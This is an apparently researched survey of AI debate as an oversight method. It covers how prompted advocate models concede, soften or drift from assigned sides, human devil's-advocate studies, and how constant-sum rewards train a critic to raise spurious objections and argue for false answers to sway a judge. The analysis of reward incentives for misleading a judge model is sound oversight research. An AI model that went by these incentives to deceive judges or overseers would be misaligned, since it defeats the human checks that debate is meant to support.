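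Models with a false answer to defend also conceded more often when the person had begun by disagreeing with them (11.0%) than when the person had begun by agreeing (2.6%). But pressure from the person can't explain every concession. About a fifth came in the model's first message, before the person had challenged any argument. In 14 of the 119 concessions, the model corrected a person who already believed the false answer it had been told to defend. A model trying to please the person would have left that belief alone, so these cases look more like a preference for the true answer than sycophancy. The concession rate also rose with each conversation in a session, from 0.8% in the first to 9.0% in the fifth, which may be an early sign of the drift that affects models in longer dialogues.

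GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, while the people in the same experiment conceded in 39 of 614. The comparison favours the model in some ways, because Jones and colleagues had removed the six questions with the highest concession rates, including the sourdough one, and the model had to defend a false answer in only about a third of its conversations. Even so, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false-answer conversations on the remaining questions. At that rate, GPT-5 would have conceded about ten times, so it probably keeps to its instructions better than GPT-4.5 did.

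The people were a fairly weak comparison group. They were online participants, not trained debaters, and they had to defend an assigned answer, which contradicted their own initial answer 48% of the time. Of those who conceded, 41% did so in their first message, which suggests they were reluctant to take the role more than defeated in argument. The results are good evidence that a prompted model can hold an assigned side more consistently than an ordinary person given the same instructions, but they don't show how it would compare with a lawyer or a competitive debater.

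### Softening without giving up the side

An advocate can keep its side while barely defending it. It may hedge, as the bridge debater does when it admits that page 31 deserves some attention, praise its opponent, or dwell on common ground. A concession rate doesn't count any of this, even though the judge receives a much weaker argument than the advocate was prompted to make.

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 try to convince a second model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of claims such as "It should be illegal to declaw your cat". The persuader's prompt told it not to agree to disagree and to keep talking until it had succeeded, but as the debates went on, both sides tended to find common ground or trade pleasantries. Payandeh and colleagues therefore ended every debate after ten rounds and added a moderator model whose only task was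 to detect loops of pleasantries.

They gave no figure for how often this happened, and today's models may do it less. The second model had no assigned side, only an instruction to state clearly whether it agreed, so it was free to change its mind. In debates where the second model began by disagreeing, GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing 16.1% of the time and GPT-4 20.3%. The pleasantries are more relevant here than these changes of opinion, because the persuader did have a side and stopped arguing for it without ever giving it up.

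Newer models soften in less obvious ways. In one of Qian's debates, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both rejected the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, Terra endorsed Inkling's conclusion but attacked two of its reasons, and Inkling accepted both criticisms, dropped its claim that university is a fundamental right, and kept its answer. This may be good reasoning by a model without a side, but an advocate that gave up its supporting arguments so readily would soon have little to say for its side.

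Qian also measured softening directly by having a model rate a fixed text, its own earlier position, on a seven-point scale after reading either the other model's actual argument or neutral filler of about the same length. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. After strong agreement from the other model, this happened in 1 of 87. Inkling's rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 comparisons after pushback. Because the filler was about as long as the argument, a longer conversation alone can't explain the lower ratings. The results also suggest that softening varies from model to model as much as conceding does.

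An advocate can be polite without conceding. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, advisors acknowledged the other person's view about half the time, for example by calling it a common thought. Models did this more when they were defending a false answer. Acknowledgement correlated with failure to persuade, but the correlation disappeared after controlling for other features of the conversation, such as how much the person was resisting. Flattery correlated with success, even when the analysis used only the advisor's opening message and controlled for what the person had written first, though it may not have caused the success. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, and GPT-5 conceded less.

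Counting softened replies therefore requires judgment, unlike counting changed answers. Qian asked an outside model to rate replies that the debaters had already labelled themselves. It rated 19% to 28% of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement, and 7% to 21% of the "leaning disagree" replies as strong disagreement. Relying on the debaters' own labels would have understated both how far some had softened and how firmly others had objected.

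### Where concessions concentrate

Prompted advocates in these experiments usually keep their side. Of the 119 concessions by models that Jones and colleagues found, 118 came from a model defending a false answer. When models defended false answers, the concession rate ranged from zero on many questions to 54% on the sourdough question, and it fell to zero when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 on a slightly easier set. The position and the model are therefore better guides than an average rate to whether a prompted opponent will concede.

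This unevenness partly helps a judge. If two models defend opposite answers and one concedes, the judge has good reason to think the conceding side is wrong, because in these conversations a model almost never abandoned a true answer. But models conceded mostly on questions where the judge needed the least help, such as the sourdough claim, which a person can check with pencil and paper. When a false answer was hard to expose, the model usually kept defending it, so the judge can infer very little from the absence of a concession.

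The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from one study of two OpenAI models in short conversations with people, most of whom weren't experts on the questions. An opposing model that quotes the right page in every round would put much more pressure on a weak position. That might lead to more concessions, or teach the judge more even without them.

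## When facts or the model's own opinions override the role

The advisors that gave up their side in conversations with people were almost always defending a false answer. An instruction to argue for a side therefore competes with other influences on the model, such as the documents in its context, the facts it learned in training and the opinions it expresses when it has no assigned side. Experiments with political statements and moral dilemmas give some idea of when models stop following the instruction, and of how well they argue for a side they would not have chosen.

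### Advocates that receive a fact check

Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested TRUST, a system that grades political statements. Three models evaluate each statement, one critically, one neutrally and one charitably. Each model scores the statement's facts, its respect for opponents and its emotional appeal from −2 to +2, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a grade. The system is useful only if the three models actually take different views.

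The test used 30 English statements, such as "Austerity measures after 2008 accelerated economic recovery in Europe", and 30 German ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fact-checked each statement five times, and Mistral Large merged the five checks into one report, keeping any finding that appeared at least twice. Each advocate received the statement and this report and wrote five texts per statement, for a total of 150 texts per role and language. Mistral Large then read each text and guessed the advocate's role from whether the text tried to legitimise the statement, discredit it or do neither. Dietrich measured role fidelity by how often the guess was right.

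In the first run, on the English statements, fidelity was 89% for the neutral advocate (OpenAI's GPT-5.2), 80% for the critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 10% for the charitable advocate (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). The classifier labelled 69 of Claude's 150 texts critical and 66 neutral.

A model that followed the prompt would have behaved much as Claude did here, even though the behavior looks like abandoning the role. The instructions told the charitable advocate to interpret ambiguity positively and to score generously in borderline cases. All the advocates also received a passage stating that when a model's training conflicts with the fact check, "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence". Dietrich acknowledges that this rule suppressed the charitable role for statements that the fact check had refuted.

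Dietrich therefore revised the prompt to tell the advocate to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context even when the fact check contradicted the statement, and not to let the fact check override its charitable stance. The advocate was still supposed to be honest about contradictions when scoring facts. With this prompt, Claude's fidelity on the English statements rose to 39%.

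The table shows fidelity by the advocate's own score for the statement's facts. A score of −1 means the statement selectively distorts the facts, 0 means it is an opinion or unverifiable, and +1 means it is largely plausible. The figures for Claude and Mistral Large come from the revised prompt, and those for Gemini come from a separate test of the critical role.

| Advocate's own score for the facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, charitable | Mistral Large, charitable | Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical |
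|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | no texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 | 0% of 75 | 31% of 32 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 58% of 55 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 95% of 57 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 | no texts | no texts | 0% of 22 |

Claude always kept the charitable role when it judged the facts largely plausible and never did when it judged them distorted. Dietrich calls this the epistemic floor effect and argues that no wording of the prompt can remove it, because the revised prompt helped with unverifiable statements but not with contradicted ones. (Dietrich's tables give slightly different counts of distorted cases, 71 and 75, but both report zero fidelity for Claude in those cases.)

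### How firm the floor is

Two prompts are a small basis for a claim about all prompts, and neither included an instruction to defend the statement whatever the evidence. Both were requests for an evaluation, so reporting a false claim as false was consistent with the instructions. The advisors that Jones and colleagues tested, which were told to persuade and allowed to make false statements, usually kept their side even when it was false. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to the prompt, but an advocate allowed to mislead seems to hold its side far better than one that must also be fair.

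How often facts or opinions override the role also depends on the model. Mistral Large kept the charitable role in about a third of the cases where it judged the facts distorted. Overall, it kept the role in 67% of English cases and 68% of German ones, compared with 39% and 48% for Claude. When Claude left the role, it more often argued against the statement, while Mistral more often went neutral. Dietrich's drift figures imply that 57 of Claude's 150 English texts argued against the statement and 35 were neutral, compared with 15 and 33 of Mistral's 144. Both failures leave the claim undefended in a debate, but an advocate that switches sides also gives the judge a second opponent of the claim.

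Mistral's lead may come partly from the method. Mistral Large had merged the fact checks and classified the texts, which in this comparison included its own. Dietrich had chosen it as the classifier because it wasn't one of the three original advocates, but that reason no longer applied once it took the charitable role. It may recognise its own style of charitable argument more readily than Claude's. The classifier's accuracy figures don't settle this, because they compare its labels with the assigned roles and not with human judgments. A mismatch could mean that the advocate drifted from its role or that the classifier misread the text.

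Another difficulty is that the advocates also assigned the scores for facts. Given the same statements and fact checks, Claude judged the facts distorted in half of its texts and Mistral in fewer than a quarter. Part of being charitable may be judging the facts more leniently. An advocate also gives its score and its reasons in the same run, so a text that calls a statement distorted will nearly always read as an attack on it. The sharp line at −1 may therefore arise partly because the score and the text express the same judgment.

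The significance tests also treat the 150 texts as independent, but five texts by one model about one statement tend to resemble each other. Dietrich reports that some statements produced perfect fidelity while others produced the opposite stance every time. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 150, and the reported p-values overstate the certainty. The gap between Claude and Mistral is still fairly credible for these statements, because it appeared with both languages and with two different fact-checkers.

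The comparison of fact-checkers is the best evidence that the fact check itself affects an advocate's fidelity. Dietrich repeated the tests with reports from a model by the search company Perplexity, which found an average of 2.5 contradictions per German statement, compared with 1.3 for Gemini. Only one of the four comparisons showed a clear effect: Claude's fidelity on the German statements fell from 48% to 33%, although the statements and the prompt were the same. Its fidelity on the English statements rose from 39% to 45%, which could easily be chance, and Mistral's didn't change significantly in either language.

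### Critics fail on sound claims

In the first run, the critical role held at a rate of 80%, compared with 10% for the charitable role. Dietrich suggests that this reflects an asymmetry from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. On this view, one contradicting fact is enough to make a defence collapse, but supporting facts don't stop a critic in the same way.

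Dietrich supports the asymmetry by noting that the critic kept its role 78% of the time at a score of −1, where Claude never kept the charitable role. But a distorted statement is easy to criticize and hard to defend. Statements with sound facts are the hard ones for a critic, and in the 54 texts where Gemini scored the facts at +1 or +2, it never kept the critical role. The classifier labelled all 54 charitable. So each advocate abandoned its role when it judged that the facts were against it, and the critic's better average is probably due in large part to how many of the statements were easy to criticize.

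Even that average is unstable. The table's figures give Gemini a fidelity of 52%, compared with 80% in the same role in the first run. The prompts differed between the two tests, and Dietrich doesn't explain why the critic did so much worse in the later one. The failures in the first run were also milder, and only 6 of 150 texts were labelled charitable. In one case, Gemini had to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which mainstream economics supports. It endorsed the claim in two of five attempts.

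A critic that endorses a correct answer instead of attacking it has dropped its role for the same reason Gemini did, although endorsing the answer would be the right response for the "Honest Broker" critic of Kenton and colleagues.

### Opinions in the weights

Fact checks can't account for every departure from the role. With the revised prompt, Claude kept the charitable role in 48% of its English texts about economic and social policy and 50% of those about claims on which the evidence is divided, but in only 18% of those about ideological positions. One of these positions was that reducing foreign aid to countries that don't align with US interests is a prudent and fair use of taxpayers' money, and no fact check can refute a judgment about fairness. Several of the ideological statements also contain factual claims, so the 18% doesn't isolate the effect of opinion, but it does suggest that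 a model's own leanings can work against a role as contradicting facts do.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility directly by staging debates between Republican and Democratic agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Its models are now several generations old (the main one was a version of GPT-3.5), but the design is still useful because it changes an agent's prompt and its weights separately.

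Each partisan had a persona prompt with a name, a life story and a position on all four topics. A third participant, the default agent, was told only "You are an American", so its answers reflected the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round of turns, the researchers asked every agent to rate from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. No agent could see another's ratings or its own earlier ones. The researchers ran 40 debates on each topic, with different personas each time, and averaged the results.

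The default agent's ratings stayed almost constant, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards them, mostly in the first round. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default agent leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republican agent moved considerably towards that view. Where the default agent favoured neither side, both partisans moved towards the middle.

The partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent took no part in the debate, so its persuasion alone does not explain the drift. Even two Republican agents talking only to each other drifted this way, whereas like-minded people usually push one another further in the direction they already lean.

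Something other than the weights could have caused the drift. GPT-3.5 may have written the personas as moderates, or debate may draw any speaker towards compromise. So Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the weights and reran the debates with the original persona prompts. To change the weights, they gave the open model Mistral 7B a partisan persona, asked it 100 general questions about politics 20 times each, and trained it to predict its own 2,000 answers. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

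After training on Republican answers, all the agents, including the Democratic ones, whose prompts had not changed, rated climate change as a less serious problem and illegal immigration as a more serious one. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

The rerun debates used the same prompts as before, so the shift in ratings must come from the weights, either directly or through the arguments of other agents running on the same weights. Heavier training also moved the ratings further. For racism, the default agent's final rating was 8.4 before training, 5.1 after the lightest training and 1.9 after the heaviest, which adjusted about sixteen times as many parameters. The heaviest training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.0% to 48.6%. Adding a second stage, in which the model learned to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, cut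 the rating to 0.4 and left the MMLU score at 57.0%.

Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend this kind of training to make agents hold a viewpoint consistently, unlike prompts, whose effect they call temporary. Their results support that for an agent whose persona matches the training. But the same training makes it harder for the opponent to keep its role, because the opponent runs on the same weights and now drifts towards a point further from its own side. Training a political opinion into a model therefore can't produce two committed advocates from it.

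The personas were characters who could change their minds, and they were not instructed to hold their position or to win. The measure was also a private rating of how serious a problem is, which can soften while the agent's speeches stay partisan. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) addressed both points by telling the partisans to try to influence a neutral agent and having a separate model score the position expressed in each speech. It used five newer models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini.

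The Republican agents still moved towards the Democratic position over ten rounds, while the Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. When the researchers interviewed the agents alone beforehand, using personas with detailed life stories, at least 89% of the Republican agents' answers fitted their politics in every model. So the drift happened in the debate and wasn't a failure to understand the role. However, the scoring model, Mistral 7B, has political leanings of its own, and each topic had only ten debates.

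Bandaru and colleagues differ from the earlier study in finding that agents paired with others of the same party reinforced each other on some topics and became more extreme. Conversations therefore do not always move toward the model's own leaning, and an ally can help an agent keep the partisan position it was prompted to take.

### Keeping to a side the model doesn't favour

A stricter prompt can stop a model from giving up its assigned side, though the model may then argue less persuasively. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the instructions included "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance", and no fact check contradicted the debaters. The questions were matters of opinion, so the researchers had to establish what each model believed to tell whether it was arguing against its belief.

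The researchers defined a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently. They put 300 questions, mostly short moral dilemmas, to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One asked whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The results are therefore about firm opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that their way of measuring belief is fairly weak.

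Next, the researchers told each model that it would have to convince a judge and gave it a description of the judge's character, written to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend. All four models abandoned their own view much more often than when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini did so more often as consultants, with no opponent, and the two OpenAI models did so more often in debates.

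The researchers interpret this as sycophancy, but the prompt had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, which is easier when arguing for the side the judge already favours. The experiment shows that models will drop an opinion for a tactical reason, but not that they would do so merely to please.

In the debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. To compare the debaters, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference D between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins:

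probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of about 111 and Gemini about −88. That 199-point difference predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its belief and debates in which it opposed it, and all four rated higher when defending it. When the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as strong as o3 in debates where each argued for what it believed, but it was much weaker overall because it did so much worse when arguing against its belief.

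This could mean that a model argues better for what it believes, but the judge's own opinions are a simpler explanation. Haiku tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was defending it. On average, 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on a question went to one side, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a judge with no preference. Many of the dilemmas also have an answer that most people would call right. One asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. If the debaters and the judge all believe the trainer should not, the debater arguing from belief will usually win even if both sides argue equally well. A cleaner test would use questions on which the debaters disagree with each other and the judge has no settled view.

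The setup may also have handicapped the unwelcome side. The prompts told debaters they were addressing the judge with the described character, but the actual judge, Haiku, had instructions only to be objective. A debater arguing for the side a vindictive judge would like may have appealed to a desire for revenge that the actual judge didn't have.

However, GPT-5-chat more often preferred the arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs, finding them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it, without being told which was which. In most of the comparisons, the arguments against the model's belief also attacked the opponent more.

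The researchers suggest that lying takes effort, at least for people, and that this effort produces longer and more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this fully applies to models. A debater with the less obvious case may also need more examples to make it. The model arguing a side it didn't believe wrote what a careful reader considered the better argument but still lost more often, so the side mattered more to the judge than how well it was argued.

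### What role-play does to human listeners

Psychologists have also compared people who argue for a side they didn't choose with people who believe what they argue. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter helped a group more than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth describes this experiment and an earlier one in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

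In the earlier experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. All the participants favoured low compensation, and every message they received was scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants who faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their existing view.

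The 2001 experiment gave groups a management problem and varied what they knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one version they did not know it, in another they knew the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and in a third they knew the advocate believed the case. A sincere dissenter used the same script but had no assigned role. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more solutions and more creative ones, and the advocate known to believe the case did no better than the other two advocates.

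Since the words were the same, the difference must have come from what the listeners thought they were hearing. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't hope to change that person's mind. The problem in the debates between models was different, since the judge didn't know which side a debater favoured and could respond only to the text. A human judge who knows that a prompt assigned the sides might discount both debaters, as Nemeth's participants discounted the devil's advocate. But Nemeth counted ideas and solutions, whereas a judge in an AI debate has to reach a correct verdict, and a little detachment from the speakers may help with that.

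Assigning a devil's advocate can help a group whose members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups' tendency to keep investing in a failing option. They formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed at the start, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of the groups. Groups with both initial disagreement and a devil's advocate became less likely to persist with the failing option.

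### What arguing a side does to the speaker

Competitive debaters are more like a prompted model, because a random draw decides which side they argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before and just after a debate of about an hour. They could win money for accurate answers.

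Before the debaters were assigned sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those who had to support a motion rated factual claims that favoured it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close either gap. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly shrink the effect, and most of the shift in factual beliefs remained at the end of the tournament the next day. The effect was only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, and the factual beliefs of more experienced debaters shifted roughly half as much.

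Preparation is part of the cause. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not correct for having searched harder on their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

In the models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, the assigned politics faded during the debate and the leaning in the weights remained. The human debaters showed nearly the opposite pattern. During the debate, the difference in factual beliefs between those whose politics did and didn't fit the motion shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4, while the difference due to the assigned side shrank only from 7.2 to 5.1. The human debaters had a contest to win, whereas the persona prompts gave the models no incentive to hold their positions, which may explain much of the contrast.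 Models do show something like self-persuasion within a single conversation, as when Qian's model debaters became far more certain of an answer once they had stated it.

The tournaments also offer a better test of whether belief makes an advocate more persuasive. Debaters were randomly assigned to sides, and the organisers tried to choose motions with good arguments on both sides. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose views matched their side. Schwardmann and colleagues call this correlation only indicative because it was weak, so if belief gives a human advocate an advantage, it is probably small.

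## How a reward for winning produces a partisan

The tournament debaters had a contest to win, while the political personas that drifted towards the model's own views had no incentive to hold their positions. Training can set up such a contest.

### One step of training

Suppose a developer is training a critic, and the critic must review the answer that the 12-tonne lorry may not cross the old bridge. The answer is correct, because page 31 lowers the limit to 10 tonnes. One training step goes roughly as follows.

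1. The model, prompted as the critic, writes several critiques of the answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one critique might confirm the answer while another claims that the lower limit applied only during repairs.
2. A judge model reads the question, the answer and one critique, and rules on the answer. It does this separately for each critique.
3. A fixed rule turns each ruling into a number, the reward.
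4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that critiques like the high-scoring ones become more likely and critiques like the low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model plays the next game. In self-play its opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent has changed too.

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each game, and each player's reward was their share of the votes. If six votes favored Alice's solution, she received 0.75 and Bob, the critic, received 0.25. A single vote would have given one player the whole reward, whereas averaging lets the reward reflect smaller gains in persuasiveness.

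They trained both players at once. For each problem, the software picked one turn at random, played the game up to that turn, wrote several versions of it and played each version on to a verdict. Only the text of that turn affected the update. The earlier turns were identical across versions, so any difference in reward came from the turn itself or from chance in the rest of the game. In the two-turn game, about half of each batch trained the model as Alice and half as Bob. The judge's weights never changed, so both players adapted to the same judge throughout training.

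Kenton and colleagues use Bob only in training. They keep only Alice's first response when they deploy the model, and they write that they mostly don't care what Bob does as long as that response is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has a similar goal for debate in general, to find rules and rewards under which training both players leads the first one to answer correctly. Designers who think this way choose Bob's reward for the pressure it puts on Alice, and may accept that it makes Bob's arguments one-sided.

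### Why a constant-sum reward removes concession

Leaving aside penalties for length and formatting, Alice's reward in this experiment is r, the share of votes that accept her answer, and Bob's is 1 − r. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2018 proposal used a zero-sum game, in which the rewards add up to 0. Subtracting a half from each player's reward makes this game zero-sum too, without changing what either player should do.

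Under this rule, Bob lowers his own reward when he helps the judge accept a correct answer. In an invented example, the judge accepts Alice's correct answer 7 times in 8 if Bob confirms it, which gives Bob a reward of 1 − 7/8 = 0.125. If he raises a spurious objection, the judge accepts the answer 5 times in 8, and his reward is 0.375. The judge still rules correctly most of the time, but the spurious objection triples Bob's reward.

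If Bob starts out agreeable and writes four critiques of this answer, three that concede and one that objects, their average reward is 0.1875. Many training algorithms compare each response with the average of its group, so the objection scores 0.1875 above average and each concession 0.0625 below. The update makes objections more common, and training on the next correct answer has the same effect.

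Under light training pressure, this growth follows the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. If p is the share of Bob's critiques that object, p rises by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) × (0.375 − 0.125). Here objecting has the advantage over agreeing, so training works against the habits left by assistant training. If Bob hardly ever objects at first, the change starts slowly because p is close to zero.

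The general condition is short. Let A_c be the probability that the judge accepts the answer after Bob concedes, and A_o the probability that the judge accepts it after he objects. Bob earns 1 − A_c or 1 − A_o, so objecting pays more whenever

A_o < A_c.

Whether the answer is correct affects the condition only if it makes the judge harder to sway. A perfect judge accepts every correct answer whatever Bob writes, so A_o and A_c are both 1 and Bob earns nothing either way. The reward then neither discourages nor favours conceding, so Bob's behaviour on correct answers depends on his prompt, his earlier training and whatever carries over from games in which the answer was wrong.

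Conceding gets a higher reward than objecting only if the judge trusts an answer more after a bad objection than after an explicit confirmation from Alice's opponent. This could happen with a clumsy critic, but judges seem unlikely to behave this way in general.

Warning the judge about Bob may not help much either. Kenton and colleagues tell the judge in its prompt that Bob is instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. This probably makes the judge discount spurious objections, which raises A_o. But a judge who expects Bob to object should find his concessions especially convincing, so A_c may rise too and the gap may remain.

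As Alice improves, Bob spends more of his training attacking correct answers, which puts an honest Bob at a greater disadvantage. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained through debate solved about 75% of the validation problems at its peak. If the training problems were similar, about three out of four solutions that Bob saw at that stage were correct, and he could gain votes against them only by misleading the judge.

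Knowing which behaviour a reward favours doesn't establish what a model will learn. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied a variant of debate in which one player breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their agents didn't reliably learn the behaviour that the theory of the game predicts, and instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. The prediction about concession is safer than most because it only requires the model to do more of something it already does sometimes. As predicted, Bob conceded often early in the training by Kenton and colleagues and rarely towards the end.

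### Penalties for false objections, payments for agreement

A designer who wants Bob to concede when Alice is right has to change the payoffs. Suppose that a checker catches a spurious objection with probability d and takes k off Bob's reward each time. The objection now earns 1 − A_o − dk on average, so conceding pays more only if

dk > A_c − A_o.

With the invented numbers, the gap on the right is 0.25, so a checker who catches half of the spurious objections needs a penalty above 0.5. That is more than such an objection earns on average. Cancelling Bob's reward when the checker catches him would deter him less. A spurious objection would then earn 0.375 × (1 − d), which falls below 0.125 only if the checker catches more than two thirds of such objections.

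The designer can also reward agreement. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes such a reward for a model that reviews short programs. The researchers took correct programs, changed each in one place, and kept the changed versions that failed at least one test. The model either calls a program correct or gives an input meant to make it fail, and software checks the input by running both the program and the original on it. Calling any program correct earns 0.3, a valid counterexample earns more, and a false one earns nothing.

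The table compares the three rules using invented probabilities. The judge accepts a wrong answer 6 times in 8 after a concession and 2 times in 8 after a valid objection. The penalty is 0.6, and the checker catches half of the spurious objections and never flags a valid one. In the last row, a proven flaw earns 1.

| Reward rule | Correct answer, critic concedes | Correct answer, critic objects | Wrong answer, critic concedes | Wrong answer, critic objects validly |
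|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Constant-sum with penalty | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 for agreeing, 1 for a proven flaw | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the penalty, a critic that knows an answer is correct does better to concede, but Bob is often unsure. If he objects, he gains 0.5 when the answer is wrong and loses 0.05 when it is right. Objecting therefore has the higher expected reward unless he is more than about 91% confident that the answer is right. A penalty just large enough to deter deliberate falsehoods still gives him reason to object to answers he thinks are probably right. Under the last rule, he should object only if he has more than a 30% chance of proving a flaw.

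That threshold changes with the reward for agreement. The critic earns 0.3 even when it approves a program with a bug, so if that reward is too high, the critic can do best by approving everything. Often penalizing valid objections would have a similar effect.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic on free-form answers, which have no single right solution. The critic picks one criterion that the answer may fail, and an external validator tests that criterion and supplies the critic's reward. A spurious objection therefore earns nothing, however persuasive it sounds. This works only if the validator can tell whether the answer meets the criterion, but debate is mainly meant for questions that are hard to check.

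If nothing outside the debate checks the players' statements, the judge has to. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to punish misleading statements that the other player exposes, even if the debate then fails to settle the question. They also wanted judges to reward a player who admitted ignorance and successfully argued that the question was too hard to answer. The value of d then depends on how well Alice can expose Bob and on whether she gets a chance to reply. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, she couldn't reply because the game ended with Bob's critique.

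### Comparing two speeches for the same side

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. The labels record which response is better, but not by how much.

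Arnesen and colleagues had more information than that, because their judge gave a confidence in each side. They took two speeches that defended the same side of the same question and gave each a reward equal to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. They then turned the two rewards, r0 and r1, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

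target preference = σ(γ(r0 − r1)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when the rewards are equal. The constant γ, set to 7 for debaters, controls how far a given gap between the rewards moves that probability from 50%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the debater has to defend the false answer "yes, the lorry may cross". It writes two opening speeches. Speech A quotes the 15-tonne limit on page 3 and insists that the lower limit applied only during repairs. Speech B quotes page 3 but admits that page 31 deserves some attention. The opponent gives the same opening in both cases. The debater then writes two closing speeches for each of its own openings, so the judge has four complete debates to score.

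After speech A, the judge's final confidence in "yes" is 0.45 in one debate and 0.35 in the other, so speech A earns the average, 0.40. After speech B, the figures are 0.25 and 0.15, so speech B earns 0.20. The target preference for speech A is

σ(7 × (0.40 − 0.20)) = σ(1.4) ≈ 80%.

The two closing speeches after each opening also form a pair. Both of these pairs have a gap of 0.10 and a target of σ(0.7), or about 67%. Each branched debate therefore yields three pairs. The researchers ran one such debate for each side of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs per round of training.

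The debater in this example loses all four debates, since the judge's confidence in "yes" never reaches 50%, but training still makes the bolder speech more likely. Because the target depends only on the difference between the rewards, raising the judge's confidence from 0.20 to 0.40 counts as much as raising it from 0.60 to 0.80. A model trained this way learns to argue hard for hopeless positions, and a speech that concedes will usually earn the lower reward in its pair.

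The formula also limits how far each pair pushes the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model's relative preference for speech A approaches 80%, and then the pressure from that pair stops. With the settings that Arnesen and colleagues used, and ignoring a small extra term that favours the better speech, this happens when the probability of speech A relative to speech B is about 16 times what it was at the start. A pair with rewards of 0.40 and 0.39 would have a target of only 52%, so such a small difference would have almost no effect. Standard DPO would treat both pairs as equally clear wins for the higher-scoring speech.

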